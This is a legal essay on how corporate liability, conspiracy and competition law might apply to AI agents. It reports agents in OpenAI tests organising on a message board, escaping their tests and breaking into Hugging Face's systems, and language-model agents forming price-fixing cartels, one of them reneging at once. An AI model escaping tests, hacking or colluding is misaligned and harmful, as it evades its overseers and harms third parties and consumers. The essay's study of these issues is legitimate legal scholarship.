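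It is unclear how much the conviction depended on this. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected he was a bookmaker. The bank had also told staff, in an internal memo and the branch manual, to combine a customer's transactions. The jury could therefore have convicted the bank on one employee's state of mind. According to the opinion, a single teller took all the cheques on each visit. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, instead writes that McDonough went to different tellers so that none saw the total, which would make this a purer case of divided knowledge.

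Scholars disagree about how far the doctrine should go. A broad reading can make a company guilty because of an innocent mix-up. In Elliott's example, one employee of a tax firm files a return without knowing it contains false information, while a colleague who does know is off sick. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that courts should add up employees' knowledge only when the company was willfully blind. Elliott would instead ask whether the company had built a system able to gather and act on the information the law required it to have.

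Other US courts have refused to find a guilty state of mind by combining what several innocent employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a jury found that a contractor advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had violated the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, although it had business ties in the industry that the commission's rules would affect. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the finding because the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if none of them knew or should have known that a claim was false. The appeals court held that this was too loose for a statute that Congress had not meant to punish honest mistakes. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result for securities fraud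 in *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), where it looked to the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a misleading statement.

The two lines of cases can be reconciled, because employees' knowledge can be added together in a way that their intentions cannot. If one employee knows that a tank holds petrol and another knows that it leaks, the company has the information it needs to work out that petrol is leaking. But three employees who each intend something lawful do not together intend a fraud. Even the First Circuit did not infer willfulness from combined knowledge alone. It also required flagrant indifference, which concerns how the company ran itself.

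### Reading intent from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that courts can find a company's intent mainly in the systems it adopts and runs, including its procedures, pay schemes, default settings and habits. She calls this theory systems intentionality. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) compares the company to a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake, even if a helper beats the eggs while thinking about something else. If the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but keeps leaving out steps and producing pancakes, we should conclude that the cook means to make pancakes. A company could still claim that it made a mistake, but Bant would require the company to prove it. Correcting the problem promptly would help its case, and repeatedly failing to correct it would count against it.

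The theory reached the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid the college for each student still enrolled on a set date early in the course, and the student then owed the government 120% of the fee. Recruiters earned commission only if the student was still enrolled on that date. Some pressured people to enrol, answered questions on their behalf or offered them free laptops.

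The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned each new student without the recruiter present, and it withdrew students who had not begun the course and could not be reached after repeated attempts. In May 2015 about half of its students were withdrawn before the fee fell due. To reverse a fall in revenue, the college dropped both safeguards from 7 September 2015. Its monthly income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December, according to *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (Bant, 2024).

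The regulator alleged that this was unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits in trade. The college replied that it had never intended its recruiters to misbehave. The High Court unanimously rejected its appeal, though the judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot relied on the lower courts' findings about what the college knew and why it changed the process. Justice Gordon drew on Bant's work and wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems". She inferred from the college's removal of the safeguards that it intended to profit at its students' expense. Justice Edelman held that a company can have an intention that no individual in it holds. In his view, the college had adopted misconduct as a means to higher profit, not for its own sake. The blog post *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) quotes the judgment at length.

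It is less certain how many judges accepted the theory. Bant finds it "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts both as supporters, which would make a majority of the seven judges. Cheong also argues that English courts have been moving the same way without admitting it, in cases about when a parent company owes a duty of care to people its subsidiary has harmed. But those cases concern negligence, which does not require intent.

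*Productivity Partners* is also a weaker precedent for intent without a guilty individual than Edelman's reasoning suggests, because the court could have reached the same result from what people knew, as in the Bank of New England case. The college's key staff all knew about the recruiters' misconduct and the enrolment of unsuitable students. Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, supported the changes and was personally liable for his part in them. The college's chief executive had admitted his part shortly before the trial. The ACCC's *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties* puts the penalties for the college, its parent and Wills at A$30.4 million.

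An earlier case about a college called Empower is a better test. The regulator did not allege that any officer knew of any particular act of misconduct, and recruiters had no scripts to follow. Justice Gleeson, then a trial judge, nevertheless found an unconscionable system. Empower had used untrained recruiters on commission in disadvantaged areas, paid for some of the laptops the recruiters offered, and had no process for ensuring they obeyed consumer law. She described this as "callous indifference", which is closer to recklessness than to a wish to cause harm.

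Australia's federal Criminal Code contains an older version of the same idea. A prosecutor can prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the part of the business where the offence took place. For offences of negligence, the Code lets a court add together the conduct of any number of employees, agents and officers. Prosecutors have rarely tested these provisions. They also supply only the mental part of an offence, because the Code still requires an employee, agent or officer to have done the physical act.

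### Whether an algorithm can be part of a company's mind

Programs do the physical act in a growing number of cases, and *The Extended Corporate Mind*, a 2020 article by Mihailis Diamantis, argues that they may do some of the company's thinking too. The article builds on an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts what it contains. Diamantis applies this reasoning to companies. If a bank now relies on an algorithm as it once relied on a loan officer's judgement, the algorithm's processing may be part of how the bank thinks.

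A company is responsible for a loan officer who deliberately rejects applicants because of their race. If it replaces the officer with software that does the same, there may be no employee whose intent a court can attribute to the company. This loophole could let the company reduce its liability without reducing the harm. To close it, Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for an employee when it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it.

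The main objection to treating a program as an employee is that this is not current law. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, says that a company could traditionally think and act only through humans, though it adds that the High Court has now allowed attribution directly from a company's systems. Respondeat superior requires an employee or agent, and in law an agent is a person who acts for another. California's Civil Code provides that "any person may be an agent", which does not obviously include software. A judge who treated a program as an employee would extend criminal liability beyond what legislators had enacted, which courts are usually reluctant to do.

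Bant's theory partly avoids this objection because it does not require the program to have a mind. She treats algorithms as tools, with no more legal standing than the cook's food processor, and looks for intent in the company's choice of tool and settings. Edelman similarly accepted that a company may be responsible for automated processes that arise out of a system its senior people authorised. But Bant also assumes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making". That is a reasonable description of a program that charges fees automatically, but it fits less well with agents that debate and disagree about whether to break into a company, because it is much harder to tell from the settings what such agents will do.

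### Applying the theories to the Hugging Face intrusion

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court would combine the warnings that had reached different people at OpenAI before 8 July. The leaders who handled the takeover of the shared server did not know about the agents' message board, but this would not matter because other staff did. The court would therefore treat the company as having known that its agents could organise themselves, get out of a test and seize a machine.

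The nonprofit LASST's claim under section 502 of the California Penal Code depends on knowing access, but the employees' combined knowledge still lacks the fact most important to that claim. On the published facts, no employee knew before 20 July that agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and combining the other facts employees knew cannot supply that knowledge. Proof that staff had noticed the agents' use of Hugging Face credentials in May would add to the combined knowledge, but a court would still have to infer that OpenAI knew this was happening again in July, not just that it might be.

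The agents' records contain the missing fact, but a court could use it only by treating an agent as an employee. The court would then not need to combine what several employees knew, because one employee's knowledge is enough under respondeat superior. Otherwise, it could apply the collective knowledge doctrine only to the human warnings.

LASST may be able to combine those warnings without the First Circuit's decision, which a California court would not have to follow. California's Civil Code treats a principal as having notice of what its agents know and should, with ordinary care, tell it. The team that saw the message board in May arguably should have told the people running later tests. But this is a civil-law rule about notice, and a court might hesitate to use it to prove the mental element of a crime, even in a civil suit.

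The judge's questions in the Bank of New England case are more useful for judging how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI made repairs after the July takeover but restarted the tests within two days without the software that checks agents' reasoning for misconduct. Elliott's approach would count this heavily against OpenAI, because the company had a way to collect the information it needed but had not used that method in these tests. The First Circuit also let the jury use the bank's later conduct as evidence of its earlier attitude. The bank waited about nine months after learning of an investigation before it reported McDonough's withdrawals, but OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day its staff made the connection, which makes flagrant indifference harder to prove.

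Systems intentionality shifts the focus to what OpenAI chose to run. OpenAI ran persistent, collaborative agents without hacking filters or monitoring, and it resumed the tests after a serious warning. Bant treats omissions as part of a system's design, so the missing monitoring would matter as much as anything OpenAI did. The system clearly shows an intention for agents to attack software inside the test. It also seems fair to infer that OpenAI knew the main features of its own test, including the lack of monitoring.

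An intention to break into other companies is much harder to find. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, which would make no sense if it wanted them there. Captain Cook College made money because unsuitable students stayed enrolled, so the harm was a means to its end. OpenAI gained nothing from the intrusion, which made its own test results less reliable. The repairs in early July also look like the kind of correction that Bant accepts as evidence of a mistake. But agents had escaped in May, June and July, and her pancake example suggests that repetition makes a claim of mistake less convincing. A court would have to decide whether patching one server was a real correction when the agents still tended to organise themselves.

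The most plausible finding is that OpenAI's system shows recklessness. *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) defends a similar category, "corporate structural recklessness". Recklessness would not satisfy section 502, which requires knowledge, but it fits the claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair. That claim resembles the one in *Productivity Partners*, because both require a court to judge a business practice as a whole against a broad standard.

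Diamantis's theory would help LASST most if a court accepted it, but it doesn't fit the facts well. Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he consults and trusts it. OpenAI's staff did not see the agents' reasoning about Hugging Face until after the attack, so they were not consulting it or relying on it for any decision. The employee model fits better on control, since OpenAI built the agents and could shut them down. OpenAI also presumably benefited from what it learned from the tests. But the agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test, which makes them look like the rogue lobbyist in the Sun-Diamond case. Diamantis criticises the rule that made the growers' company guilty of that lobbyist's crime.

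An English prosecutor with the same facts would probably fail sooner, because neither the identification doctrine nor the senior manager rule lets a court combine the warnings, and no senior manager appears to have committed a hacking offence. In Australia, the prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's culture tolerated escapes from tests, but would first have to persuade the court that an AI agent is an "employee, agent or officer" who can carry out the physical part of the crime.

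### When no company holds all the pieces

Under all of these theories, a court looks for a state of mind inside one company. If the agents belong to five companies, a court applying the collective knowledge doctrine can attribute to each company only what its own employees knew. One company's staff may have seen an agent post a stolen password on a public website, and another's may have seen an agent ask how to get into a server, but neither company knows both facts. The law treats each company as a separate person, so a court has no basis for adding their knowledge together.

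Systems intentionality reaches somewhat further, because one company's system can include other companies. The Australian colleges worked mainly through outside recruiters. One of them, the Australian Institute of Professional Education, had contracts with 35 recruitment businesses, which used an unknown number of subcontractors. It dropped businesses that missed their monthly targets but did little to check how the recruiters found students. The court treated the recruiters' conduct as part of the college's own system. Bant notes that in such cases the company must have some control over the outsiders, enough for the job they do on its behalf. It need not own them, and a contract that says they are not its agents is not decisive.

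A similar argument could work where a company puts an orchestrating agent in charge of a task and lets it hire other companies' agents. If the company pays for results, replaces agents that fail to deliver and never checks how the rest get their results, it is running its business much as the colleges did. A court could attribute the intent or indifference in that arrangement to the company. The owners of the hired agents might have a defence that they supplied only an ordinary service.

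The argument fails when agents meet on a public message board. No company designed the division of labour or chose the participants, and none can dismiss another company's agent. A court could still examine each company's own system. Bant describes a proposal to treat a retailer as knowing the risk of slavery in its supply chain if it buys clothes at very low prices from a country where forced labour is common. By the same reasoning, a company that kept sending unmonitored agents to a forum known for trading stolen passwords might be reckless about what its own agents would do there. That recklessness would not make it responsible for a plan that formed only when other companies' agents replied. Conspiracy law can hold separate parties responsible for a shared plan, but it requires an agreement between them.

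## Agents that recruit other agents and the criminal law of groups

Conspiracy is one of several doctrines that make people criminally responsible for acting through others or together with them. Judges and legislators developed these doctrines for groups of people, so each requires that some person agreed to, intended, knew of or at least foresaw something. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies them, mostly in their English form, to AI agents that recruit helpers. In the last of its five scenarios, a user gives a task to one agent, which recruits other agents, and these hire people, whom Krook calls taskers, through online job platforms for physical work. Krook compares the arrangement to a terrorist organisation divided into cells, because those in one branch may know nothing about the others. The agents may also run on models from several developers.

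Agents have begun to hire people. In February 2026, an agent posted an ad on a site called RentAHuman for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

The legal problems are harder when the user wants nothing illegal. In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked. Suppose this user is at the top of the longer chain, and the orchestrating agent has engaged other companies' agents to write the sales material, handle the money and recruit the taskers. A prosecutor could consider charging the user, the owners of the other agents, the developers or the taskers.

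### The user who started the chain

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, while the wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it directly.

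An innocent agent is traditionally a person, but prosecutors would not need to extend the term to software, because someone who steals with a program is a thief just like someone who steals with a crowbar. If the user had asked for a pyramid scheme, the number of agents in between should not affect the user's liability. But innocent agency attributes only the physical act to the person at the top, who must already have the guilty mind. A user who asked for nothing illegal does not have it.

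Agents may also do something that amounts to a different crime from the one the user wanted. Krook, citing *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), writes that the user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible result. That is no longer English law, because the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that a person who helps with one crime is guilty of a companion's further crime only if they intended to assist or encourage it. Foresight is only evidence of that intention. The rule also depends on the companion being able to commit the further crime, which a program cannot do.

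Recklessness is easier to prove. A user who had seen an agent cheat customers and then set it to work again might well be reckless. In English law, recklessness could be enough for criminal damage, but not for many of the offences that agents seem most likely to cause. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), penalises reckless damage only when it follows intentional unauthorised access.

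A user who discovers the pyramid scheme and leaves the agents running would have a poor defence, by analogy with *R v Miller* (1983). In that case, a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because someone who discovers that they have created a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it. A user who keeps the proceeds after discovering the scheme might also be guilty of money laundering.

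### The owners and developers of the other agents

Conspiracy looks well suited to a chain of agents, because the offence is the agreement itself, whether or not the planned crime happens. Under England's Criminal Law Act 1977, a person must agree "with any other person or persons" on conduct that will involve an offence if they carry it out as intended. Krook gives the example of *R v Jackson* (1985), in which the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiracy even though the plan depended on a conviction that might not happen.

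The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged assignments and a "GO" signal in writing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But a court trying a conspiracy charge cannot make that replacement, because the agents were not persons and only one company was behind them. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English judge held that a man who alone ran a company could not conspire with it, since only one mind was involved.

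The pyramid scheme involves several owners who have never communicated. People can conspire through go-betweens without meeting, so agents could carry an agreement between their owners if each owner meant to join others in the crime. Even then, the owners might not belong to a single conspiracy. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker helped separate groups of borrowers obtain fraudulent government-backed loans. The US Supreme Court held that using the same broker did not make the groups parties to a single conspiracy. An orchestrating agent that works for many unconnected users would be in much the same position as the broker.

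In some US states, conspiracy requires only one guilty mind. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a defendant can be guilty of conspiring with an undercover officer who never meant to go through with the plan. This rule comes closest to covering an agreement with a machine, but the Code still refers to agreement with another "person", and at least one human being must have wanted the crime to happen. When all the parties are machines, no such human exists. Competition law uses a looser idea of agreement, but pricing programs raise a similar problem there.

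Aiding and abetting requires no agreement, only help or encouragement, however slight. Krook mentions an English court's example of a man who is told of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would count as encouragement. Before Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, he told a Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed". Krook thinks a person in the chatbot's place would probably have been guilty too.

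The helper must also intend to help and must know the essential facts that make the conduct a crime. A company that rents out a bookkeeping agent may not know that the books belong to a pyramid scheme. Developers are further removed, and Krook thinks one is very unlikely to be guilty in the multi-agent scenario, because the agents could interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee the crime. The US Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by hosting and recommending the group's posts, even though they knew the group used their services.

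To convict someone of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must also show that somebody committed the offence, but need not convict the main offender. If only programs acted and no person had the required state of mind, there may be no crime for anyone to have assisted.

### The people whom agents hire

Taskers are the only people in the chain who do anything physical, so the police may well find them first. Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into five errands: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding the location of a major sporting event and buying tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and a person who did only one would have no reason to suspect the rest. A tasker who knows the purpose, or who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking, can be guilty even though a machine gave the instructions.

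Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each of four possible defendants in five scenarios. He finds one defendant clearly liable, ten who might be and nine who are not, and concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap. The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine appear to be the AI agents themselves, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. Another is a user whom investigators cannot identify, which is a problem of detection. The other three are the well-meaning user and the developer in the first scenario, and the developer in the fifth.

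To close the gap, Krook would make users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for dangers to society as a whole. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Strict criminal liability seems hard to justify for taskers, who usually see less of the plan than anyone else and have no control over the agents.

### Joint criminal enterprise

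War crimes courts have developed a broader doctrine called joint criminal enterprise, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out in *Tadić* (1999). Everyone who contributes significantly to a shared criminal plan, and shares the intent behind it, is responsible for the crimes that carry it out. The group needs no formal structure and can form its plan on the spot, much as agents might when dividing up work on a message board. In the doctrine's extended form, a member is also responsible for crimes outside the plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it and the member willingly took that risk.

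Two officers who agree to drive civilians out of a town, and use AI agents to do it, might therefore be criminally responsible for killings that neither of them ordered. The agents would not have to count as members of the enterprise. In *Brđanin* (2007), the same tribunal held that those who physically commit the crimes can be outsiders, as long as a member uses them to further the plan. But an enterprise needs at least two people with a common criminal purpose, so one officer with a thousand agents would not qualify, and neither would the agents alone. The officer could still be guilty individually, as someone who used the agents as a weapon.

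### Whether a court can attribute an agent's intent to a person

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can deal with agents that appear to intend things without deciding whether the agents have minds. In their view, courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes resort to fictions because they use it to allocate blame, manage risk and decide which acts have legal effect, so legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind.

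The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate attribution from legal personhood. They would let courts attribute intent through an agent to the people responsible, without making the agent a legal person.

Contract law supports this well. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs acting for two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware" of what the programs did. US contract law therefore already recognizes agreements between programs and binds their owners to them.

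The argument is less convincing in criminal law, where a conviction is supposed to reflect the defendant's own wrongdoing. If a court attributed every agent's intent to its owner, an agreement among agents would become an agreement among owners who had never heard of one another. Each owner could be guilty of conspiracy without knowing that a plan existed, which would effectively be strict liability. The approach is easier to defend in civil claims, and for companies, because courts already have to construct a company's intent. In a long chain, a court would also have to decide whether to attribute the intent to the user, the deployer or the developer.

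A Max Planck project on AI crime argues, by contrast, that agents need a legal category between person and thing. A court could then say that the agents, not OpenAI, planned the Hugging Face attack, which seems to be what happened. But that would leave open whom to punish. Krook points out that a user could replace a punished copy of an agent by opening another, while punishing the whole model would affect copies that had done nothing wrong. The law would therefore still need a rule for attributing an agent's conduct to a person or company.

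### The Senate proposals of September 2026

Legislators can instead change what the crime requires. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge for attacks like the one on Hugging Face "as the statute exists today". Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. But as with California's section 502, earlier incidents suggest recklessness rather than knowledge of a particular break-in.

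On 29 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). When he chaired a hearing on the subject the next day, Ohm told the senators that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. The other Republicans on the panel mostly worried about falling behind China.

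Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The fullest public account of its terms seems to be a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the CFAA to add criminal and civil liability for two groups:

- operators, if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking;
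- developers, if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring the prosecutions.

The mental state required of operators is unclear. A program cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the reported wording may be a garbled version of "knowingly or recklessly", which would fit Hawley's reference to reckless deployment. If the bill required knowledge, an operator that merely ignored a serious risk would not be liable. For developers, "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is lower than the reckless design that Hawley described. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, and a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

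The bill's progress is also unclear. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators "have introduced" it, but the press release carried by Targeted News Service says only that they "announced" it. There seems to be no public record of a vote.

Other Senate proposals rely on civil law or regulation. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were also discussing requiring developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks".

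The Hawley–Murphy bill would help most when agents from several companies break into a system together. A prosecutor could examine each developer's safeguards separately, without proving that the companies had agreed on anything. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help with the pyramid scheme unless the agents also broke into a computer.

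## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

Competition law punishes firms that agree to keep prices high, and it requires much less proof of an agreement than the criminal law of conspiracy does. But firms can reach the same high prices without agreeing, if each sees that the others would match a price cut and make it pointless. This is called tacit coordination, or tacit collusion. It used to be a concern mainly in markets with a few large sellers who knew each other well. Pricing programs may make it more common, because they can check rivals' prices constantly and respond within minutes.

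### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists published the best-known experiment in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions, keeps a running score of how well each has worked in each situation, and gradually settles on those with the best scores. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market, and each chose one of 15 prices in every round. They started with no information about the market and could not communicate, but each had access to the prices from the previous round. In the standard version, a unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products about 1.93.

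The programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. On average they earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs were bad at competing. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices rose back to their earlier levels over the following rounds. The first program usually lost more from the cut than it gained, so the programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such results depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

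The programs also learned slowly. The standard version took about 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Sellers could train their programs in a simulation first, but those programs might then behave differently against real rivals.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence of this in a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with just two stations, profit margins rose only where both seemed to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

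Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its instructions, the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

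The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to put its user's long-run profit first, but one added a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets, and they charged more without the reminder. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

When one agent raised or cut its price, its rival tended to do the same. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the danger of a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) interprets this as evidence that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they "fear" retaliation. The pricing pattern is the stronger evidence, because a language model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted.

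### Experiments from 2026

Later experiments suggest that tacit coordination is real but easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested patient language-model agents, meaning ones that gave a lot of weight to future profits. Two such agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Three reached 36%, though more slowly. Four reached only 11%, and five only 3%. Pairing a patient agent with a less patient one also lowered prices.

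When the researchers paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two failed completely to coordinate because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts at cooperative pricing. Both drifted towards competitive prices. This is reassuring for markets where sellers use very different software, but less so if most sellers end up using similar language models.

Agents can coordinate on more than price. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier study in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several products among themselves, again without communicating. It also cites work in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, leaving the customers worse off without any agreement.

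Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs Vending-Bench simulations in which models manage vending machine businesses and can compete at the same location. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in this competitive mode. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

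The next contest used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, each from a different developer. The models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were paying $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

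Models from different developers can make a deal when they can write to each other, though they may not keep it. Sol's emails also raise a different legal problem from the earlier experiments, because they look like an ordinary price-fixing proposal, whereas the GPT-4 agents that Fish and her colleagues tested never communicated with each other.

### Two sellers and no agreement

A small example shows how prices can stay high when each program serves only its own owner. Suppose sellers A and B offer the same drink to 100 customers a day. Each drink costs the seller $1, and each seller can charge either $1.60 or $2. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The daily profits are:

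| | B charges $1.60 | B charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1.60** | A earns $30, B earns $30 | A earns $60, B earns $0 |
| **A charges $2** | A earns $0, B earns $60 | A earns $50, B earns $50 |

If the sellers competed for only one day, each would do better at $1.60 whatever the other charged. They would earn $30 each.

Over many days this changes. Suppose each program charges $2 after a day on which the two prices were equal, and $1.60 after a day on which they differed. If A's program cuts its price once, A earns $60 that day. The next day both programs charge $1.60 and A earns $30, and then both return to $2. A earns $90 over the two days, less than the $100 it would have earned by staying at $2. Each program therefore makes the most money for its owner by staying at $2, and the customers together pay $40 a day more than they would at $1.60.

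The programs have not exchanged any messages, and A's owner does not need to know that B uses a program. But the result depends on B's program reacting quickly. If it took a month to respond, A would gain an extra $10 a day for that month, and the price cut would be profitable.

The number of sellers also matters. If five sellers share the customers at $2, each earns $20 a day, and one that undercuts the rest earns $60 that day. A price war leaves each with $12 a day, which is $8 less. The war would have to last more than five days to outweigh the $40 gain from undercutting. This may partly explain why coordination nearly disappeared with five agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

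### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Courts read all three words as requiring an agreement, which need not be written or spoken. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit lists the usual descriptions of such an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

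Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so they can rely on circumstantial evidence. They must show that the firms behaved alike and also show what courts call "plus factors", which make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two prove little because each seller has its own reason to avoid a price war. The programs in the example would match each other's prices perfectly, but a plaintiff would have almost no other evidence of an agreement.

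EU law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. Concerted practices are a wider category, but they still require some contact between the firms. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. In *Eturas* (2016), the contact was a message about capping online discounts at 3%, which a Lithuanian booking system sent to the many travel agencies that used it. The court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it.

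The law has good reason to allow tacit coordination, since a court cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore its competitors' prices, and telling the seller what to charge would amount to price regulation. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that this reasoning is weaker for programs. Courts look for communication between human managers because they cannot observe the pricing strategy in a manager's head. Since a program's strategy is in its code, the law could prohibit programs that reward high prices and punish price cuts.

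Nobody can simply read a language model's pricing strategy in its code. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* calls these models black boxes, but points out that enforcement against people also targets conduct, since no one can see how executives think. A regulator could test a pricing agent as Calvano and his colleagues tested theirs, by cutting a rival's price in a simulation and watching the response. Deciding which responses to ban would be harder, because sellers in a healthy market also match competitors' price cuts.

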